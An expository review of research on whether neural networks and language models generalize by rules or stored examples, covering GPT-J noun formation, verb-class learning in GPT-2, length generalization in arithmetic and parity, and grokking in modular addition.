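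Each model can count its examples by type frequency, the number of different words that follow a pattern, or by token frequency, the number of times those words occur. ("Token" here means one occurrence of a word, not a piece of text that a language model reads.) In the Pile, "manipulativeness" occurs 1,544 times and "manipulativity" 26 times. A model that uses type frequency gives the two nouns equal weight, while one that uses token frequency gives "manipulativeness" about 59 times the weight of "manipulativity".

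### How well each model predicted GPT-J's choices

Each score below is the share of invented adjectives for which a model and GPT-J chose the same ending. An asterisk marks a score significantly below the best in its row (p < 0.05).

| Ending | Rules, counting words | Rules, counting occurrences | Exemplars, counting words | Exemplars, counting occurrences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -able | 0.893 | 0.893 | 0.893 | 0.893 |
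| -ish | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| -ive | 0.658* | 0.662 | 0.622* | 0.688 |
| -ous | 0.657* | 0.613* | 0.610* | 0.703 |

In the first two rows, all four versions agreed with GPT-J equally often because they all chose -ity for every -able adjective and -ness for every -ish adjective. GPT-J chose -ity instead of -ness for an -ish adjective only twice, with "turgeishity" and "prienishity", both under the same wording.

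The exemplar model that counts occurrences matched GPT-J best on both variable endings. For -ous, it was significantly better than the other three models. For -ive, it was significantly better than the two versions that count words, but not significantly better than the rule learner that counts occurrences. The gap between those last two models, 0.688 against 0.662, is little more than one adjective out of 50.

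The models can predict different nouns for the same nonce adjective, as they do for "pepulative". The rule learner's most reliable matching rule adds -ity after -tive, so both of its versions predict "pepulativity". Counting similar words also favours -ity, since 88 nouns from adjectives in -lative end in -ity and only 27 in -ness. But several of the adjectives closest to "pepulative", including "manipulative", have -ness nouns that occur very often. The exemplar model therefore predicts -ity when it counts words and -ness when it counts occurrences. GPT-J also favoured -ness.

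The way of counting mattered as much as the choice between rules and exemplars. The rule learner scored higher when the models counted each distinct word once, by about four points for -ive and five for -ous. The exemplar model scored higher only when they counted every occurrence. The results therefore favour similarity weighted by word frequency rather than similarity in general.

### People count words, GPT-J counts occurrences

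Earlier research suggests that people extend a pattern according to how many different words follow it, not how often those words occur. Hofmann and colleagues asked 22 native English speakers to choose nouns for the same nonce adjectives. The exemplar model that counts different words matched the majority's choices best, scoring 0.76 for -ive and 0.64 for -ous. GPT-J scored 0.63 and 0.50, and GPT-4, a later and larger model, scored 0.44 and 0.40.

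The human majority is a shaky standard for -ive and -ous, though, because speakers agreed little more than they would by chance. An earlier version of the paper with the same title (Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2024) reports agreement of 0.10 for -ive and 0.05 for -ous, compared with 0.90 for -ish, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement.

The earlier version also compares GPT-4 with the simpler models. For -ous, the exemplar model matched GPT-4 on 80% of adjectives when it counted occurrences and 64% when it counted distinct words. The rule learner matched it on 76% and 68%. For -ive, no version did better than chance, which is 50%. The comparison gives some support to the finding about occurrences, but it does little to distinguish rules from exemplars, because the best scores differ by only one or two adjectives out of 50.

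A separate test of 2,835 rare words supports the same conclusion. People rated words with recognizable parts, such as "precancellation", as more familiar than words without them, but GPT-J did not give the words with recognizable parts higher probability. Its probabilities mostly followed how often the whole word occurs in the Pile.

### Does GPT-J store regular nouns too?

The results for nonce words do not rule out a mixed account like Pinker and Prince's words-and-rules theory, in which similarity determines the variable endings and a rule determines the regular ones. On that theory, a regular form such as "selfishness" does not need to be stored, so how often it occurs should make no difference.

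To test this, Hofmann and colleagues took real adjectives of ten kinds for which only one of the two nouns occurs in the Pile. They measured GPT-J's confidence as the difference in log probability between the noun that occurs and the one that doesn't, and compared nouns that occur at most 10 times with nouns that occur more than 100 times. Confidence was higher for the frequent nouns with all ten kinds of adjective and all 12 wordings, even for endings as regular as -ish and -less. If a rule produced the nouns, confidence should have been equal in the two groups.

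The increase was largest for the kinds of adjective where -ity and -ness compete most, and the amount of competition accounted for 75% of the variation in its size. Hofmann and colleagues explain this by similarity. The adjectives that resemble a new one in -ish all take -ness, so a memory of the particular noun adds little. Among those that resemble an adjective in -ive, some take -ity and others -ness, so that memory matters more. The researchers did not find the sharp break between regular and variable endings that one might expect if a rule handled only the regular ones.

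GPT-J holds information about individual nouns. In a related test of 48,995 adjectives, it chose the noun that was more common in the Pile 89.5% of the time. For adjectives ending in -ive, it did so 84% of the time, although only about 65% of the nouns formed from -ive adjectives in the Pile end in -ity, so GPT-J was not relying only on the adjective's ending.

But a network can store words and also apply a rule. A language model learns to give common words a higher probability, whatever produces their endings. A network that applied a rule to every adjective in -ish, and had also learned frequent nouns as whole words, would also be more confident about the frequent ones. The test therefore counts against the theory that regular forms are not stored, but not against a rule working alongside memory. It also uses only nouns that GPT-J has seen, so it can't show how the model generalizes to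 new ones.

### From a better fit to a mechanism

Hofmann and colleagues conclude that their findings "refute the hypothesis" that GPT-J uses rules to form these nouns. This conclusion is stronger than the evidence allows, because they tried only one rule learner, with its default settings, and one exemplar model. A different set of rules might fit better.

The two models also differ in how they use evidence. The rule learner bases each choice on one winning rule, while the exemplar model adds up evidence from many words. The study did not include a rule learner that combines evidence from all its matching rules, including narrow ones such as "add -ness after -pulative". Such a model could respond to close neighbours much as the exemplar model does. If it fitted GPT-J as well as the exemplar model does, the gap between the two original models would be due to adding up evidence, not to storing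 examples.

Even the best model disagreed with GPT-J on about three in ten of the variable adjectives, where guessing would disagree on five in ten. Both simpler models use only the sounds of words, whereas GPT-J takes spelled fragments as input and can also use meaning. This difference may explain some of the mismatch, and a better measure of similarity might improve the fit. The study also didn't examine GPT-J's internal workings, so it can't show whether anything like a comparison with stored words happens there.

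The safest conclusion is that neither a single default rule nor the rule learner as tested explains GPT-J's choices, and that the frequencies of particular similar words help predict them. Lookup can't explain the choices either, because the nonce words and their nouns never occur in the Pile.

The conclusion may not extend to other parts of language either. *Lexical Popularity* (Ruzzetti, Zanzotto and Caselli, 2026) measured how common the wording of test questions was in the public training text of four language models. Accuracy differed by up to 20% between questions with more and less common wording in a test of everyday physical knowledge, but only slightly in tests of grammar.

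### Do language models learn verb classes before verbs?

A finished model may not show whether it learned general patterns first or built them up from examples, so some researchers have looked at models during training. There is a similar debate about whether children learning language start with abstract categories or start with memorized phrases and generalize later.

Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, studied 450 saved versions of GPT-2 small, an early language model, from different points in its training. They used four classes of verb. In one, which includes "give" and "sell", "to the" usually introduces a recipient, as in "gave money to the family". In another, which includes "go" and "walk", it introduces a place, as in "went to the airport". They cut real sentences off after "the", recorded the probability of every possible next word, and averaged the results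 over the sentences for each verb.

They then measured how much the predictions for two verbs differed, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

D(P, Q) = H((P + Q)/2) − ½[H(P) + H(Q)]

P and Q are the two sets of probabilities, and H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. D is 0 if the predictions are identical and about 0.693 if they have no words in common.

Using these values, Jian and Manning judged that a class had emerged when its verbs were significantly closer to each other than to verbs of the other class, by a rank-based test. They judged that knowledge of individual verbs had emerged when the average divergence within a class rose. For the "give" and "go" classes, the class emerged 50 training steps before knowledge of its individual verbs. For the other two classes, verbs like "speak" and verbs like "spray", both emerged at the same time.

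Jian and Manning took this as evidence that GPT-2 learns abstractions first. As a check, they built an exemplar-based model that only counted which words occurred near each verb in GPT-2's training text. In that model, individual verbs diverged first and the classes separated later. They also found that GPT-2 learned relative clauses, such as "the person that they sold the land to", for whole classes of verbs at a time. It learned them at about step 950 for verbs like "speak" and step 1,900 for verbs like "give", so it did not at first have one general rule for them.

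### Memorizers that seem to learn classes first

Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026), in *Exemplars in Disguise*, tested whether this order of events indicates abstraction. They simulated learners that can only memorize. Each learner estimates which words are likely to follow a verb using only examples of that verb, and it has no representation of verb classes. Simulated verbs in the same class do share some likely next words, as real verbs do.

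The simplest learner starts by treating all words as equally likely and moves smoothly towards each verb's true probabilities:

estimate = (1 − α) × equal probabilities + α × true probabilities

where α rises from 0 to 1 during learning. The researchers ran it 5,400 times, covering 108 combinations of settings. In 85% of runs the classes separated before individual verbs did, in 12% the order was reversed, and in 3% the test detected neither event.

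This happens because the test for classes is relative and the test for individual verbs is absolute. The class test succeeds if verbs are closer to their own class than to the other, however small the distances, while the test for individual verbs requires the average divergence within a class to exceed 0.01. Suppose that early in learning the divergence is 0.002 within classes and 0.004 between them. The class test can already succeed, but the test for individual verbs fails. When α has doubled, the divergences are about four times as large, 0.008 and 0.016, and the test for individual verbs still fails. It succeeds a little later, although the verbs within each class differed from the start.

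Jian and Manning stated the 0.01 threshold for relative clauses, but for verb classes they described when the divergence began to rise. A rise also has to reach some size before anyone can see it, so the two tests are still unequal.

Houghton and Kapatsinski's other learner explains why Jian and Manning's exemplar-based model gave the opposite order. It sees one example at a time and estimates the probability of a word after a verb as

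(times the word has followed the verb + k) / (examples of the verb seen + k × vocabulary size)

k controls how much a single example matters. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words and k = 0.01, the first example raises the probability of the word in it from 0.1% to about 9%. With k = 1, the probability rises only to 0.2%. When k is small, verbs look different immediately because each has a different first example. When k is large, chance differences stay small, so the pattern shared by the class shows up first.

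| k | Classes first | Individual verbs first | Both together | Neither detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 98% | 0% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 41% | 17% | 2% |
| 1 | 70% | 17% | 10% | 3% |

Since the same memorizer can produce either order, the order alone can't show whether a learner uses abstractions. Jian and Manning's exemplar-based model used k = 0.5 with real text. The simulated verbs and small vocabulary make the values of k hard to compare, but testing one value can't rule out all exemplar models.

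None of this shows that GPT-2 is a memorizer. The 85% depends on the simulation settings and is not the probability that GPT-2 works this way. Houghton and Kapatsinski suggest a reason why GPT-2 might react weakly to single examples, citing Kapatsinski's *Transformers perform adaptive partial pooling* (2026). That paper examines whether GPT-2 combines evidence from one context with evidence from others, relying more on the others when the context is rare. Such pooling could explain the order of events, but a learner that does it passes information between contexts, so it lacks the pure memorization that made the simulated learners a clear counterexample.

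### Can class knowledge be separated from word knowledge?

Houghton and Kapatsinski also doubt that the question is well defined for neural networks. A network has distributed representations, meaning that it stores information about each word across many weights that it also uses for other words. Learning which words follow "give" partly involves learning what "give" has in common with "sell" and what distinguishes both from "go". Knowledge of the class may then be part of the knowledge of each verb, rather than something separate that could come first. The 1986 past-tense network had the same property.

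The doubt applies to how a network stores knowledge, but its behaviour on new combinations can still distinguish between some explanations. A learner that knows only the examples it has seen of each verb can't predict anything about a new verb. Houghton and Kapatsinski's memorizers would therefore fail a test on invented words, which GPT-J passes by answering consistently for -able and -ish.

Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, studied the order of learning in small transformers. Their artificial language has 60 words in six categories of ten. Every sentence has one word from each of the categories A, B, C, D and E in that order, plus a word from category U at the beginning or the end. The researchers trained the transformers on half of the 100,000 possible ABCDE combinations and tested them on combinations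 the models had not seen.

Because the language is artificial, Wang and colleagues could calculate how well a model can do without memorizing. They measured surprise in bits, where a sentence with probability p has −log₂ p bits. A model that has learned nothing assigns each word a probability of 1/60, which gives 6 × log₂ 60 = 35.4 bits per sentence. A model that has learned the grammar perfectly, but not which sentences were in training, assigns equal probability to 2 × 10⁶ sentences, which gives 20.9 bits per sentence. If a model scores below 20.9 bits on its training sentences, it must have memorized something about them.

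Early in training, surprisal fell towards 20.9 bits for both familiar and new combinations. It stayed near that level in the smallest transformer. In the two larger ones, it then fell below that level for familiar combinations but rose for new ones, so memorization came later and made generalization worse. This result doesn't depend on comparing a relative threshold with an absolute one.

However, the conditions favoured early generalization. The language has no exceptions, and the transformers went through the training sentences 128 times, which gave them plenty of time to memorize. Success on new combinations rules out lookup of whole sentences, but it doesn't show that the transformers had a rule about categories. Each word in a new combination had appeared in many training sentences, so the transformers could also have succeeded by treating it like other words found in similar positions.

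## Inputs longer than any seen in training

An algorithm such as column addition works on inputs of any length, while stored examples cover only the lengths that occurred in training. Researchers therefore often check whether a network has learned an algorithm by training it on short inputs and testing it on longer ones. If its answers stay correct, they call this length generalization.

A test input longer than any training example is new, so lookup can't produce the answer. The test requires knowing the length of the longest training example. Researchers know this when they train a network from scratch or fine-tune it (train an existing model further on one task). They usually don't know it for deployed models, which people have tested on long multiplication and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle.

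### From 22 actions to 48

In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) tested recurrent networks on an artificial language called SCAN. The networks read a command one word at a time and have to translate it into a sequence of actions. For example, "jump left" becomes LTURN JUMP, and "jump around right" becomes RTURN JUMP repeated four times. The grammar produces 20,910 commands of up to nine words each, from a vocabulary of 13 words.

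Lake and Baroni trained networks on a random 80% of the commands, and the best one got 99.8% of the rest right. One network reached about 93% accuracy after training on 4% of the commands. Lookup can't explain these results, but the test commands recombined pieces that were common in training.

Lake and Baroni then trained networks on the 16,990 commands that need at most 22 actions and tested them on the other 3,920, which need 24 to 48. The best network now got 20.8% right. Another, which they examined in detail, got 13.8% right, nearly all on the shortest action sequences in the test set and only on commands of eight or nine words. In training, sequences of 20 or more actions had always come from commands that long. The network failed on shorter commands that also need long action sequences, such as the four-word "jump around left thrice", which needs 24 actions. This suggests that it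 relied on similarity to training examples.

Some of the failures occurred because the networks stopped too early. When Lake and Baroni supplied the correct output length, the best network's score rose from 20.8% to 60.2%, but it still fell as the outputs got longer, from about 96% at 24 actions to 23% at 48. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) later found that well-tuned networks with attention do generalize to some degree on SCAN. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) reports that convolutional networks did better than recurrent ones but made unsystematic errors, which suggests that they had not fully mastered any of the rules.

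### Fifteen tasks and several kinds of memory

The Chomsky hierarchy, from theoretical computer science, classifies tasks by the kind of memory a machine needs to solve them for inputs of any length. Parity, the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s has an odd number of 1s, needs only two states, "odd so far" and "even so far". Reversing a string needs a stack, from which the machine can take only the top item. Duplicating a string needs a tape that the machine can read at any point.

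Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, graded 15 tasks in this way. They trained 20,910 networks on lengths up to 40 and tested them on lengths 41 to 500. The table gives the percentage of output symbols the best run got right on five of the tasks.

| Task | Memory needed | Recurrent network | With a stack | With a tape | Transformer | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
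| Parity | Fixed states | 100 | 100 | 100 | 52.0 | 50 |
| Reversing a string | Stack | 62.0 | 100 | 100 | 62.3 | 50 |
| Duplicating a string | Tape | 50.3 | 52.8 | 100 | 52.8 | 50 |
| Binary addition | Tape | 50.3 | 52.7 | 100 | 54.3 | 50 |
| Sorting | Tape | 27.9 | 78.1 | 70.7 | 91.9 | 20 |

The recurrent networks largely followed the hierarchy. They apply the same weights to each symbol, so a longer input only requires repeating a learned step more times. Delétang and colleagues also examined the internal workings of some of these networks. On the reversal task, the network with a stack put each symbol on the stack until the input ended and then took them off, which is the textbook algorithm. On parity, the plain network's internal states formed four clusters, one for each combination of the parity so far and the last symbol.

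Transformers did not fit the hierarchy. They could sort, but they failed at parity, one of its simplest tasks. Delétang and colleagues suspected that the cause was the way transformers mark positions. In the first layer, activity on strings of length 50 looked much like it did on the training lengths, but at length 150 it was completely different.

### Parity in fine-tuned language models

Those transformers started from random weights. In *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*, Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022) instead fine-tuned four of Google's pretrained LaMDA models, with 244 million to 64 billion weights, on parity for strings of 10 to 21 bits. Their second task used short computer programs in which each line sets a variable to true or false. The models were nearly perfect at the training lengths, but their accuracy fell quickly on longer inputs, and the largest model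 generalized little better than the smallest.

In another version of the parity task, Anil and colleagues kept every string at 30 bits and varied only the number of 1s. They trained on strings with 10 to 20 ones and tested on strings with 1 to 30. Accuracy was 100% inside the training range and no better than chance outside it. Unfamiliar positions can't explain the failure outside the range, because every string had the same length. They concluded that the models count all the 1s at once instead of going through the string bit by bit. A network would produce these results if it combined a general counting step with a lookup table that stored whether each of the 11 counts from 10 to 20 is odd.

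Anil and colleagues also trained models to write a scratchpad, which lists intermediate results before the answer. For 1 1 0 1, the scratchpad is 1 0 0 1, the parity after each bit. Each step is easy, but the models still failed on longer strings, making mistakes even in the first few steps, which they got right on short strings. The researchers then added padding to keep the relevant bit at a familiar distance, which helped but did not solve the problem.

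### Why an 11-digit sum goes wrong

Addition shows more exactly how positions can cause a failure. Attention by itself takes little account of order, so engineers usually add information about position. In the simplest method, called absolute position encoding, the network receives

input at position i = vector for the token + vector for position i

and training adjusts the position vectors along with the other weights. If no training example uses position 51, training never adjusts that position's vector, which keeps its random starting values. An attention head that finds digits by comparing position vectors then compares meaningless numbers, even if every other part of the procedure is sound.

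Relative encodings use the distance between two tokens instead, but longer sums also bring new distances. The tens digits are three tokens apart in 42 + 39 and four apart in 142 + 139. For two n-digit numbers, the distance between matching digits is n + 1, so a model trained on numbers of up to ten digits has only needed distances up to 11, and adding 11-digit numbers requires 12. If the model uses a distance of 11 instead, it attends to the token next to the matching digit.

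*Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (Zhou, Alon and colleagues, 2024) reports this kind of error. Models trained on numbers of up to ten digits often added neighbouring digits instead of the correct pair in 11-digit sums. The researchers divide addition into finding the right two digits and adding them with the carry. The adding step has only 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 possible inputs, and even short sums cover all of them. Finding the digits is the step that changes with length. Consistent with a failure in that step, errors were about equally common with and without a carry.

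### Reversed digits, index hints and Abacus embeddings

Researchers have made the task easier in several ways, one of which is to write the digits in reverse. A language model writes its answer from left to right, but the leftmost digit of a sum can depend on every column, as in 381 + 619 = 1000. If the model writes the units first, each new digit depends only on two digits and a carry. The model can work out the carry from its own output, because a column produces a carry exactly when the digit written there is smaller than the sum of the two digits above it.

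Index hints label the digits, so that 42 + 39 = 81 becomes a4b2 + a3b9 = a8b1. The model can then find the units digits by locating each label b and reading the digit after it, however far away it is. Transformers easily learn to do this with induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier copy of the current token and retrieve what followed it. During training, Zhou, Alon and colleagues took each run of labels from a random place in an ordered list of 102, so the labels needed for longer sums had already appeared in training. Without hints, none of the position encodings they tried worked beyond the training lengths.

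Their best recipe combined reversed digits, index hints, position numbers randomized during training, and a position encoding called FIRE, which rescales each distance between tokens to stay between 0 and 1 at any input length. After training on up to 40 digits, the best of ten models got more than 98% of 100-digit sums right.

Index hints double the length of the answer. *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (McLeish, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by putting the same information into the position vectors. Its "Abacus" embeddings number the digits within each number, starting from the units, so digits in the same column share a position vector. During training, the numbering starts at a random value from 1 to 100. A 20-digit number that starts at 100 ends at 119, so the network learns vectors for far more positions than any one training example uses.

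| Study | Longest sums in training | Longest sums answered well |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou, Alon and colleagues | 10 digits | 10 digits |
| Zhou, Alon and colleagues | 20 digits | 25 digits |
| Zhou, Alon and colleagues | 30 digits | 45 digits |
| Zhou, Alon and colleagues | 40 digits | 100 digits |
| McLeish and colleagues | 20 digits | 120 digits |

In the four experiments by Zhou, Alon and colleagues, the maximum length the models could handle grew faster than the training length. A failure after training on ten digits is therefore weak evidence of how the same design would perform after training on 40. McLeish and colleagues also tried repeating the same layers several times, feeding the input in again each time. With Abacus embeddings, this raised average accuracy on sums longer than those in training, up to 100 digits, from 92.9% to 99.1%.

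### Ten runs with the same data

Zhou, Alon and colleagues trained ten models on the same examples in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. All ten were perfect on sums of the lengths seen in training, but their accuracy on longer sums varied widely. According to McLeish and colleagues, the results ranged from nearly perfect accuracy on 100-digit sums to 0% on 90-digit sums. Changing only the order of the examples also made a large difference, although some starting weights did well in any order.

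Held-out accuracy was perfect for all of these models, so it can't be used to predict which will generalize to longer inputs. Anil and colleagues found the same for parity when they varied training settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each weight change. Model size didn't predict success at adding long numbers either. A model with 5 million weights got about 80% of 100-digit sums right, while a model with 268 million got fewer right.

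The choice of which run to report therefore matters a great deal. For their main results, both Delétang and colleagues and Zhou, Alon and colleagues used the best of ten runs, which shows what a type of network can learn but not what a typical run learns. McLeish and colleagues reported the average of three runs, which is closer to a typical run, and found fairly consistent results.

### Which tasks have a short program

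*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) proposed an explanation for why transformers generalize to longer inputs on some tasks and not on others. It is based on RASP, a programming language whose operations mirror what a transformer's layers can do. The paper's restricted version, RASP-L, has no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. A RASP-L program can compare two positions or move to the next or previous one, but it can't do other arithmetic with positions, such as halving them.

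They conjecture that a transformer is likely to generalize in length if three conditions hold:

- a single transformer could do the task at every length
- a short RASP-L program solves the task
- the training data are varied enough that no shorter program fits them but fails on longer inputs

An induction head can copy a string of any length as long as no letter occurs twice. Suppose the input is "a c d b" and the model has written "a c" so far. The induction head finds the c in the input and copies the letter after it, d. If c occurred twice, this method could fail because a different letter might follow each c.

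Now suppose the input is "a b a a b" and the model has written "a b a". The letter a occurs three times in the input, followed once by a and twice by b, so the last letter written doesn't determine the next one. The model has to identify the next letter as the fourth and copy the fourth letter of the input. That takes arithmetic with positions, which RASP-L doesn't allow. In the experiments, models trained on strings of up to 40 different letters copied strings of 50 perfectly, but models trained on strings made of only two letters failed at longer lengths.

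Counting, sorting and finding the most common item also have short programs, and the models generalized on all three. Plain addition and parity lack short programs, and the models did no better than chance on inputs only five tokens longer than those in training. The conjecture also helped the researchers change both tasks so that the models generalized better. For parity, they labelled the bits and had the model write down the running parity at each 1. Every model trained this way on strings of up to 40 bits then got strings of 50 bits right.

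The conjecture has weak points. Nobody has a practical way to find the shortest program for a task, so a failure to find one may only mean that the researchers missed it. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues don't claim that a trained transformer contains the program. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) questions whether a short program makes a task easy to learn, since a large transformer with random weights initially mixes many computations.

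### A guarantee with an unknown threshold

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) proved part of the conjecture in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*. They consider the class of tasks that one idealized transformer could solve at every length, using positions only through a repeating pattern, such as odd and even positions, and through relations between nearby tokens. They also define a related language, C-RASP, whose programs count tokens and compare the counts. Any task that can be solved by a C-RASP program with the same limits on how it uses positions belongs to this class.

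The theorem describes an idealized form of training. For each length n, this training selects a transformer that is correct on every input up to length n/2 and is almost as simple as possible. The measure of simplicity penalizes extra layers, large weights and high numerical precision, among other things. For tasks in the class, once n exceeds some length N₀, the selected transformer is correct on every input up to length n.

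The proof depends on the fact that only finitely many algorithms fall below a given level of complexity. Each wrong algorithm gives a wrong answer at some input length, and training on that length rules it out. Once training covers enough lengths, only correct algorithms remain. This partly answers Kripke's sceptic, because a limit on complexity would leave only finitely many versions of "quus" to propose.

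Huang and colleagues also proved that some tasks lie outside the class. If the input has two halves of N tokens each, a transformer of the permitted kind needs only about C × log N bits about the first half to process the second, where C doesn't depend on N. Copying N random 0s and 1s requires all N bits. N eventually exceeds C × log N, however large C is, so no transformer of this kind can copy arbitrary strings of every length. The same holds for adding n-digit numbers. The successes with 100-digit sums don't contradict this, because index hints change the task and Abacus embeddings change how the network marks positions.

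To test the theory, Huang and colleagues trained transformers on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on up to 150. The results matched the theory on eight algorithmic tasks and on 17 sets of strings that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognize. The transformers generalized on the 13 sets for which the researchers had found a program and failed on the four for which they had proved there was none. One task they failed looks easy to a person, which is deciding whether the last letter other than e in a string of a's, b's and e's is a b. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) points out that transformers can in principle compute all the tasks in the RASP-L study, so whether a task can be written in these program languages predicts generalization better than whether a transformer can compute it.

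The theorem assumes perfect knowledge of the short inputs and a perfect search for the simplest solution, neither of which real training provides. It also gives no value for N₀, so it doesn't establish whether training on 50 tokens is enough for a particular task or whether it would take 5,000.

### Failure without lookup

A network can fail on longer inputs without having memorized the shorter ones. It may have ended its output too early, as in SCAN, or added correctly but chosen the wrong digits to add. It may also have learned an algorithm that works only on short inputs. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) reports such a case, in which failure on longer lists could mean that the network had come to rely on the algorithm that does not generalize to them.

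Adding index hints or Abacus embeddings means training a new network. If the new network succeeds, that shows the design can learn addition, but not that the original network had a sound procedure and failed only because of its position marks. The original network's errors are more direct evidence. Answers that come from adding digits next to the correct ones suggest that its adding step works, whereas random digits in the answer would not.

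Unfamiliar positions don't fully explain why models fail on longer inputs. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) describes transformers trained with randomly shifted positions, so that they had seen every position used in the test. This improved their accuracy on longer inputs but did not make it perfect. McLeish and colleagues trained models to sort up to ten numbers of up to ten digits each. On lists of up to 30 numbers with up to 30 digits each, the model with the best combination of embeddings sorted only 4.5% completely correctly.

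### Right at five times the length, wrong at fifty

Success on longer inputs rules out lookup and makes copying from similar examples unlikely, since a 100-digit answer has to be right in every column. It doesn't establish that the network will be right at every length, and some limits are built in. The list of index hints has 102 labels. Abacus training covers positions up to about 120, and the models stop generalizing at about that length. McLeish and colleagues say that a wider range of starting values would raise this limit, but it would still be finite.

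Small errors also add up. If a network gets each column wrong with probability e, independently of the others, it gets a whole n-digit sum right with probability (1 − e)^n. An accuracy of 98% at 100 digits implies an e of about 0.0002. With the same e, accuracy would be 82% at 1,000 digits and 13% at 10,000, even though the network follows the right procedure throughout. A gradual decline like this is therefore compatible with an algorithm, and Delétang and colleagues explain the slight declines in their successful networks this way.

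A heuristic can also pass the test. Suppose a model writes the leftmost digit first and works out each carry from the three columns to the right, assuming that no carry enters them. It makes an error only when each of those columns adds up to 9 (probability 0.1³) and a carry does enter them (probability about one half). This happens in about one column in 2,000, so the model would get about 95% of random 100-digit sums right, but it would fail on every sum in which a carry has to travel the full length of the number.

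Zhou, Bradley and colleagues similarly found that, with index hints, models that wrote digits in the usual order generalized to longer random sums but not to sums with carry chains longer than any in training. Models that wrote the digits in reverse passed both tests. When the researchers trained on sums with carry chains of all lengths, the models that used the usual order passed too. Length tests are therefore much more informative when they include the long inputs on which a shortcut is most likely to fail.

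Index hints and Abacus embeddings mark which digits belong together, which is half of the addition method taught in school. A network that reaches 100 digits with this help has learned to add columns and pass on carries, but it has not learned to line the numbers up.

### Tests and proofs from 2025 and 2026

*The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025) tests parity with a scratchpad on strings of up to 200 bits, five times the training length of 40. Replacing its method of giving related tokens matching positions made results significantly worse. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) repeats a layer more times for longer inputs. Copying, parity and addition then each require only repeating a simple step, and this approach generalized better than the baseline.

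*Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) uses 125 sets of strings, compared with Huang and colleagues' 17, and tests strings of up to 500 tokens, ten times the training length. A model counts as successful if its accuracy stays close to its original level beyond 100 tokens. The researchers choose the training settings that do best on the longest test strings, then repeat the training with different starting weights. As with the best of ten runs, this measures what the design can do under favourable conditions.

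*Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers* (2026) extends the C-RASP approach to models that write out intermediate steps. It finds that length generalization stays limited if the model has a fixed set of symbols, but that an unlimited set would in principle allow any computation. This is consistent with experience using index hints, since longer sums need more labels.

*Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations* (Ito, Puri and colleagues, 2026) replaces tests on ever longer inputs with a proof. The paper's transformer evaluates logical expressions such as "(true and false) or true". Each pass through the network simplifies the expression by one level, and the passes repeat until a single value remains. The network has only 280 adjustable weights for this task. Training on expressions one and two levels deep gives these weights values that people can interpret, and Ito and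 colleagues prove that a network with such weights correctly evaluates expressions of any length.

The proof covers inputs that nobody could ever test, but it depends on the network being designed to simplify its input one level at a time. In training, the network only had to learn what each logical operation does, and the depth-1 examples are enough to show that.

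## Modular addition and delayed generalization

Modular addition works like addition on a clock face. Three hours after ten o'clock it is one o'clock, because the hours start again after 12. Mathematicians write this as 10 + 3 = 1 (mod 12), and any whole number p can replace 12. The answer is the remainder after dividing the ordinary sum by p. Each input has p possible values, so a table with p rows and p columns covers every possible pair of inputs.

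Modular addition is simple enough that researchers can read a network's procedure from its weights instead of judging the network by its answers on longer inputs. They can also watch a network move from using stored answers to using an algorithm during training.

### A jump in accuracy long after memorization

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained transformers with about 400,000 weights on tables of this kind, mostly with p = 97. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with nothing to indicate that 5 comes after 4, so it had to learn how the numbers relate from the equations alone.

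In their best-known run, Power and colleagues trained a network on a random half of the table for division mod 97. The network got nearly all the training pairs right within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half stayed near chance, about 1 in 97, until around step 100,000, and the network needed almost a million steps to get those pairs right too. Power and colleagues named this delayed jump "grokking".

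For tens of thousands of training steps, the network behaved like a lookup table, answering the training problems correctly and guessing on new ones. Anyone who stopped training then would have concluded that it could only memorize.

The delay depends strongly on the amount of data. Power and colleagues trained a network on part of a table showing how rearrangements of five objects combine. When about 25–30% of the table was in training, cutting the data by a further 1% raised the median time to generalize by 40–50%. With much more data, accuracy on training pairs and unseen pairs rose together. On some other tables, the network never generalized within the allotted steps. One was the table for x³ + xy² + y (mod 97), where it failed even with 95% of the table in training, although the formula is short.

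### Adding angles

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what one such network had learned. The network was a one-layer transformer with just over 225,000 weights. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 pairs for p = 113, and it generalized after about 10,000 passes through the training data.

The network places the numbers around a circle. For a whole number k, called the frequency, it represents a by the cosine and sine of the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p. The frequency is the number of times the sequence from 0 to p − 1 goes around the circle. The network then adds the two angles, using identities from school trigonometry:

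cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

A third identity gives every possible answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

This score reaches its maximum of 1 when c equals a + b or differs from it by a multiple of p. The network never has to subtract p, because going once around the circle has the same effect. It then takes a weighted sum of the scores from several frequencies and outputs the answer with the highest total.

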